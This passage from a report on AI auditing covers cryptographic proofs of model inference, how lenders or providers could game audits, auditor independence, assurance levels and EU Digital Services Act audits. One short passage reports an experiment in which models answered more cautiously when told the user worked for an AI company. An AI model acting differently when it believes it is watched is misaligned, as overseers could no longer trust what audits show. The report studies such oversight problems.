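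Language models are far larger. Two earlier systems were zkGPT, which proved an inference of OpenAI's old GPT-2 model in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor, and zkLLM, which handled models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the output of Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters. FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion.

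| System and model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaramuzza and colleagues, credit model | 0.74 seconds per decision | 21 kB | 0.15 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | About 224 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request | 17 seconds | Yes |

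The zkLLM figures come from a test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The times are not directly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and processed different amounts of text.

FlashProve is fast for the size of its model partly because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the provider commits to the parameters once, in about 39 minutes, and can then prove about 16 million requests. Each proof takes between 72 and 94 times as much GPU time as answering the request normally.

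At the speed in the table, one Nvidia H100 could prove an audit of 3,000 short questions in about eight hours. That is practical for a yearly audit, but proving every customer's request would require more than 70 times as many GPUs.

Solberg points out that by default a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the preceding text. That is enough for a question with a one-word answer, such as whether to approve a loan, but much less useful for a chatbot's paragraph. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, also reports a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, so a long contract or conversation would not fit.

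Sable can prove a whole reply, including the model's random choices, for about 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model's parameters. Sable is therefore suitable for models whose parameters are already public.

### The accuracy lost to whole numbers

Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can differ between machines or even with the number of requests a machine handles at once. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a whole-number version that behaves slightly differently from the original.

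Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard collection of text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. The effect on useful tasks may be smaller, since whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, according to Solberg.

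A provider can avoid this mismatch by giving customers the whole-number version as well. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the rounding error of such tools at up to 0.1%, so only applicants very close to the cutoff could get a different decision. But in an audit set with 200 people per group, each changed decision moves the gap by up to half a percentage point, which could matter to a lender right at the limit.

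### What a valid proof leaves open

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They are right that a proof can replace disclosure for a narrow question, such as whether a fixed model approved two groups at similar rates in a fixed audit set. But as they also acknowledge, proving that software meets its specification does not make the specification lawful or sensible, so someone still has to examine what went into the computation.

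Suppose 1,000 people from group B applied and the lender approved 400 of them. Before committing to its register, it deletes 200 of the refused applications. The approval rate in the register is now 400 out of 800, or 50%, the same as for group A. The lender will probably pass if the audit set is large enough, and its proof will be valid. The same is true if it records false incomes or puts applicants in the wrong group.

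The proof also can't show that the legal test is a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. A lender can prove the result of a cherry-picked model as easily as the result of an honestly chosen one, because the commitment doesn't record how many models the lender tried and discarded.

The lender might also use a different model for its customers, a problem Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. A similar substitution has occurred in American elections without fraud. Kroll and colleagues report that, in many cases, officials replaced certified voting software with updated versions because they wanted new features or bug fixes.

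The proof software can be wrong. Sable, for example, calculates with numbers that wrap around at a prime $p$ of about two billion, much as a clock wraps around at 12. If a sum in the model can exceed $p$, a wrong result may look correct, and a dishonest provider could exploit this. Solberg therefore had to prove that this overflow cannot occur.

FlashProve's developers proved that their protocol is secure using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Pogorelec notes that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running program match. An auditor would need an expert to compare them.

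Proofs make it unnecessary to disclose the parameters for this one purpose, but these gaps make it hard to defend the broader claim that they make disclosure unnecessary in general. The auditor still needs evidence about the data, the lender's procedures and the model's history, and most of it has to come from people and records.

### Data supplied by a regulator

One way to stop the lender from trimming its register is to prevent it from choosing the applicants. In the design by Scaramuzza and colleagues, a regulator approves a reference dataset, and the proof works only for applications from that set. The lender has to commit to its model before it sees those applications.

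This works well only once, because the lender sees the applications when it runs the model. The regulator therefore needs new applicants, with honestly recorded details, for every audit. If those applicants differ from the people who apply to this lender, the proven gap could be far from the one its customers experience.

### Proofs over live decisions

Kroll and colleagues propose that the decision-maker prove it followed its rule in every real decision. For each case, it publishes commitments to the rule, the input and the outcome, along with a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule to the input gives the outcome. If the commitment to the rule is the same for everyone, anyone can see that the decision-maker used the same rule throughout. The proofs can also cover properties of the rule, for instance that changing an applicant's sex would not have changed the score.

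This is already practical for a small credit model. At 0.74 seconds per decision, proving 100,000 decisions would take a desktop computer about 21 hours. The lender could then prove the approval gap over the whole year's applications. The result would have no sampling error because it would cover everyone who applied, unlike every earlier estimate from an audit set.

The lender could still leave applicants out of the published record. To prevent this, it would have to give each applicant a receipt for checking that their decision is included. If the lender omits 100 refusals and 1% of applicants check, there is a 63% chance that at least one notices. If 5% check, the chance is over 99%. Receipts would not reveal wrong group labels, and a loan officer could still override the model after it produced its score.

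A provider of a large language model can feasibly prove only a sample of its replies. Suppose the provider commits each day to a log of all its replies, and a regulator then picks 300 at random and demands proofs. If 1% of the replies came from another model, the regulator has a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions uses of this kind, including detecting secretly substituted models and helping to verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

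Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, not the model customers use. When two next words are almost equally likely, that version may produce a different one, and an honest provider then can't prove its own reply. Song's system checks randomly chosen pieces of the ordinary computation and allows for normal rounding.

The price is a weaker guarantee. By default, Song's system reliably catches a provider only if at least half of the computation, measured by cost, is wrong or at least half of the words break the sampling rule. A provider that replaced 49% of the words in every reply would pass. Each category of check uses 105 random samples, which seems like a lot for detecting such blatant cheating, but a provider could keep generating proofs in secret until it got a lucky one. Allowing for $2^{64}$ attempts, its chance of success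 in one category is still at most

$$2^{64} \times (1-0.5)^{105} = 2^{-41}$$

Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth raises the total from 315 samples to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Song has tested a version that needs less computation, with 153 samples and random numbers from an outside source, on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. It took 450 seconds of GPU time. The proof that this version reveals nothing about the model is still incomplete.

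*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that commits to all the intermediate results for a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. But each proof has to include the parameters along the path, so it reveals part of the model. A small change elsewhere in the network could also escape the check.

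### Proof of training

A provider can also prove how it trained a model. ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, proves that a secret model was trained on a secret dataset using a stated procedure. The provider can then use it to answer questions about the model or the dataset, such as whether the dataset contains a particular copyrighted work. Scaramuzza and colleagues report that ZkAudit supports real image-recognition and recommendation models.

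A proof of this kind would expose a lender that edited its parameters by hand after training, but not one that trained many models and kept the most convenient. The auditor would still need a plan that the lender registered before training to detect that. The proof also does not verify the dataset, so a lender that trained on invented loan records could still produce a valid proof.

Size is a bigger obstacle here than for single replies. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for language models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Proving the covered operations for one 512-token challenge took 16 to 131 seconds. Committing to the parameters took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion, or about half an hour for the largest model.

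A training run on a trillion tokens contains about two billion passages of that length. Proving them one after another, at 131 seconds each, would take about 8,000 years. The developer can therefore prove only a sample of the training, and a brief manipulation could fall outside that sample. A complete proof is much more realistic for the lender's small model, which was trained on a few thousand loans.

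### When a sealed processor is cheaper

For a large language model, a trusted execution environment adds far less computing time than FlashProve. It slowed ordinary use of GLM-5.1 by only 6.7%, whereas FlashProve multiplies GPU time by at least 72. It also runs the original model instead of a whole-number version. An auditor who wants to send thousands of secret prompts to a chatbot should use a trusted execution environment on a neutral company's machine.

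A proof is worth the extra computation when the parties can't agree on a host, or when the evidence has to convince people who distrust the chipmaker. The provider can generate the proof on its own computers, and physical access to them doesn't help the provider prove a false result. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for on-demand audits, where someone may need to check a single decision again months later.

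Evidence that has to last for decades needs a type of proof that will stay hard to forge. The tools that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested rely on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, so anyone with such a machine could forge proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this risk for a bank audit that matters for five to ten years. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions, which researchers expect to withstand quantum computers.

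Computing time hardly affects the lender's choice, because its credit model is small and 400 proofs take five minutes. The main expense would be paying specialists to convert the model into a form the proof software accepts, and to convert it again whenever its design changes. Those repeated conversions alone may make a sealed processor cheaper for a lender that redesigns its model every few months.

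## Judging the auditor and the report

Judges, regulators and buyers usually learn of a proof or an attestation from a sentence in an auditor's report, and they rarely see the evidence themselves. They have to decide whether the auditor was able and willing to find a fault, and whether the tests support the conclusion.

### Who chose and paid the auditor

Investors have long relied on auditors paid by the companies they audit, with mixed results. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, and investors learned that Andersen had approved misleading accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited the other services auditors may sell to companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them.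 Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, though they point out that conflicts of interest are still a problem in accounting.

Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may want next year's contract. Accounting rules therefore treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that earned all its fees equally from the six companies in the White House accord would receive almost 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that specialists in frontier AI may need a higher threshold.

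A company that chooses its own auditor can also keep trying until it gets a good result. As calculated earlier, a lender with a true approval gap of 10 points has a 16% chance of passing a simple audit with 200 applicants from each group. If it commissions five such audits, each with new applicants, its chance of passing at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.16)^5 \approx 0.58$$

A lender can hire several auditors and publish only the audit it passed, even if every auditor was honest. A reader should therefore ask whether the lender hired other auditors and what happened to their reports.

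Insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues favour research into these options but call the evidence limited. In one of the few direct tests, economists led by Esther Duflo ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Some factories in the experiment instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked by other people. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered on its own. Rechecking may also work less well for AI audits, because a judgement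 about AI risk is harder to check than an emissions reading.

### Firms, inspectors and institutes

Commercial audit firms can grow quickly and are used to handling confidential records. Their main weakness is that they depend on the client. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord does little about this because it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. Desai runs an audit firm that would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A firm that helped design a company's safety controls, for example, shouldn't be the one to assess them.

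State inspectors don't depend on fees from the companies they inspect, and they may have legal powers to obtain evidence. But governments find it hard to recruit AI experts and keep up with new models. At the end of 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, while its American counterpart had far less. A government may also want its own country's companies to succeed.

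A state can use private auditors without giving the audited company a free choice of auditor. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes the "skilled person's report" under Britain's Online Safety Act. The regulator, Ofcom, either commissions the report itself or has the platform commission it with Ofcom's approval.

Accreditation means that a recognised body has checked an auditor's competence and independence and can withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues propose such a programme for frontier AI, with separate qualifications in areas such as biosecurity. Accreditation would keep out incompetent auditors but could not guarantee careful work. Accounting firms are already supervised, yet *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that the UK regulator fined one of them, BDO, £6.5 million in 2025 for faking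 audit evidence over several years.

Donor-funded institutes such as METR can refuse company fees, so they have no paying client to lose over a harsh report. They may still lose future access, and this worry affected the wording of METR's report on OpenAI. Readers should also check whether an institute's donors own shares in AI companies.

Personal ties can threaten an auditor's independence as much as money can. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, who calls placing auditors inside AI companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would reduce this risk, but the company would have to explain its systems to each new team.

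All these organisations compete for the same few people. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Apollo Research then had about 15 to 20 staff, so a project like its current one at OpenAI, which has six people on site, would have taken about a third of them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Few groups could meet that standard alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit, and that academics train to do some of the work. Because many experts own shares in AI companies, Brundage and colleagues would let people other than the lead auditor take part if they disclose their shares,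 but would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit.

Legal liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but too much can make them timid. A small auditor might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if one lawsuit could bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as someone remains liable for any harm. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their reports by name, a practice that has improved results in accounting.

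### What the report should contain

If an auditor reports only that it "found no evidence of discrimination" by the lender, readers can't tell whether it tested anyone. A more useful report would state that, between 2 and 13 March, the auditor picked 1,212 people from each group at random from last year's complete register and submitted their applications to version 14 of the model. It would also give the measured approval gap of 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 7. Readers could then see that the result doesn't prove compliance, because the interval extends past the 5-point limit. A judge could also ask whether version 14 made the decision in dispute.

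*Audit Cards* (2025), by Staufer and colleagues, proposes a standard checklist for this kind of information. A card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed their work. A complete and truthful card doesn't guarantee that the audit was good, but the checklist makes omissions easy to notice.

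Readers should pay particular attention to the audit's scope. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. An auditor may test a company's well-known chatbot while a riskier model runs internally, or confirm that the public service is secure while the model's parameters sit on a poorly guarded server. A model that is safe in conversation may become dangerous once it can run programs.

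The report should list what the auditor left out and why, mark redactions, and include the company's objections with the auditor's replies. If the company refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as accounting standards allow. Someone with the same access should be able to repeat the audit's main steps.

### Four levels of assurance

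Accountants give either limited assurance or, after collecting more evidence, reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for frontier AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors can catch mistakes but may miss deliberate deception.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries and some internal documents, mostly about one system | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
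| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating, unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

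The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out or promote such audits, so they stand to gain if demand for audits grows.

A high level doesn't mean a company is safe, since an auditor can be very sure that its safeguards are bad. The levels also don't fit every audit neatly. Apollo's project at OpenAI resembles level 2 in its length and access to staff, but its scope is much narrower.

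An auditor who trusts the lender's list of applicants can offer less assurance than one who checks it against receipts that applicants kept.

### The Digital Services Act audits

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish their yearly audits, so anyone can check them against the criteria above. Albert found that three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of the first 19 reports. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, notes that EY audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. EY also audits the accounts of their parent companies, Meta and Alphabet, so an unwelcome opinion could put more than one contract at risk.

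The Act calls for reasonable assurance, but the auditors offered much less for recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte.

Platforms must let users change how their recommendations work if they offer several options. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors checked this in 2024:

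| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor reported | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Recommendations changed after a user changed the options | Positive |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | The options existed and were easy to find | Positive |
| TikTok | KPMG | Too little evidence that the options worked throughout the year | Negative |

TikTok's controls may look the worst in the audit conclusions only because KPMG demanded more evidence than other auditors did. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two platforms differ. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, adds that X's auditor planned to test the recommender system but lacked the resources.

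The audited companies also influenced the criteria. EY agreed with Meta not to interpret the law, and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. The Act forbids ads that use profiling if a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Meta's audits relied on the age the user had entered, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 counted as an adult. The reports made some of these definitions public, so regulators and critics can now challenge them. Facebook, for example, considers that a user breaks the rules "frequently" only after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the user for 24 hours.

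Auditors often gave no opinion on the most disputed duties. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG reached none on six provisions for TikTok. The audits of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on the platforms' main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The auditors explained that the European Commission was investigating these matters and might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects they also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them.

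The Act lists only three possible opinions, quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023): "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". Auditors who cannot reach an opinion may explain why, but Holznagel argues that the Act does not let them skip a duty because it is under investigation. Auditors who skip such duties are understandably cautious, but they leave readers with the least information about the duties of greatest concern.

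An auditor can give opinions during an open investigation, as FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, did. It found that X had not properly assessed or reduced its systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no opinion on the matters under investigation. Changing auditors is legal, and some EU rules on financial audits require it, but X was able to replace a critical auditor with one whose industry group advised against giving such opinions.

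The Commission expected "a clear opinion" on compliance when it adopted its audit rules, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. By December 2025 it had not formally addressed the missing opinions, Albert reports. The Commission and national regulators did, however, search the audit reports and the platforms' own risk assessments for common risks, according to Scott (2025) in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*. On 4 December 2026 the Commission invited public comments on how the Act is working, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

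### How long a finding lasts

An audit of version 14 of the lender's model says little about version 15. Brundage and colleagues want every audit result to state the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when one of them changes significantly. They would review slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the system's behaviour continuously. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require a new audit. For the systems in this report, reasonable triggers might be:

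| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The lender retrains its model or moves the cutoff | Repeat the test of the approval gap |
| The lender adds a new input or serves a new kind of customer | Choose new test applicants and repeat the test |
| Loan officers start overriding the model | Audit the final decisions as well as the model's answers |
| A chatbot gets new tools, filters or standing instructions | Repeat every test they could affect |
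| An AI company begins a major training run or has a serious incident | Review the decision and the safeguards immediately |

Even without a model update, the approval gap may grow if the lender's customers change. The lender could therefore give the auditor a continuous random sample of real decisions.

The betting test suits this kind of monitoring because the auditor can check it after every decision. But suppose the auditor restarts it after each monthly update and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year could then be as high as

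$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the auditor should wait until the imaginary gambler's wealth reaches 480 times its starting value instead of 40. A real breach then takes about two thirds longer to detect.

Desai describes a commercial scheme that retests AI agents every quarter. An agent that changes every two weeks would go through about six versions between tests. Automated tools can look for changes in a model's typical answers between tests, but they don't show whether a change is harmful.

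How well any test reflects ordinary use is also uncertain. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce varied what it told models about who was talking to them. The models answered slightly more cautiously when told the user worked for an AI company. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when nothing in its input suggests that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past conversations don't help anticipate new problems. An auditor therefore needs deliberate tests as well as samples of ordinary use.

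### Do audits change what companies do?

*AI auditing* (2024), by Birhane and colleagues, reviewed audits by regulators, journalists, campaign groups and others, and found that only some of them led to accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) mentions one success from the review, a fine that Britain's privacy regulator imposed on TikTok for misusing children's data. That regulator had its own power to punish TikTok, so the case is little evidence of whether reports that companies commission lead to accountability.

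Audits can also work without a fine. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems in AI models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. A developer can do this at little expense if the flaw is specific and the model isn't yet on sale. A company has less reason to act if the fix would hurt its business. Pornhub, for example, refused again in 2026 to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that checks would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

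Overall, positive audit conclusions on individual duties rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These figures come from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which uses analysis by KPMG, a firm that audits platforms itself. They appear to exclude duties on which auditors gave no opinion. The change may reflect better compliance, more lenient auditors or the addition of new platforms.

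Clearer rules may have more effect than another audit against vague ones. Scott and Jahangir found that most platforms now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in 2025. There has been less progress on broader risks. In *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), ECNL found five major gaps in the platforms' assessments and doubted that the assessments, in their current form, make companies accountable.

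Critics therefore worry that an audit can make a dangerous system look trustworthy, which Birhane and colleagues call "audit-washing". Accountants call a related problem the "expectations gap". The public often believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues reply that even a limited audit provides evidence beyond the company's own claims, and that stating the audit's level of assurance helps prevent misunderstanding.

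This defence works only if people see the limits. A purchasing manager may look at a certificate and never open the report, so the certificate should name the version tested, the main exclusions, the level of assurance and the conditions under which it expires. If the auditor gave no opinion on an important duty, the company shouldn't be able to advertise the result as a pass.
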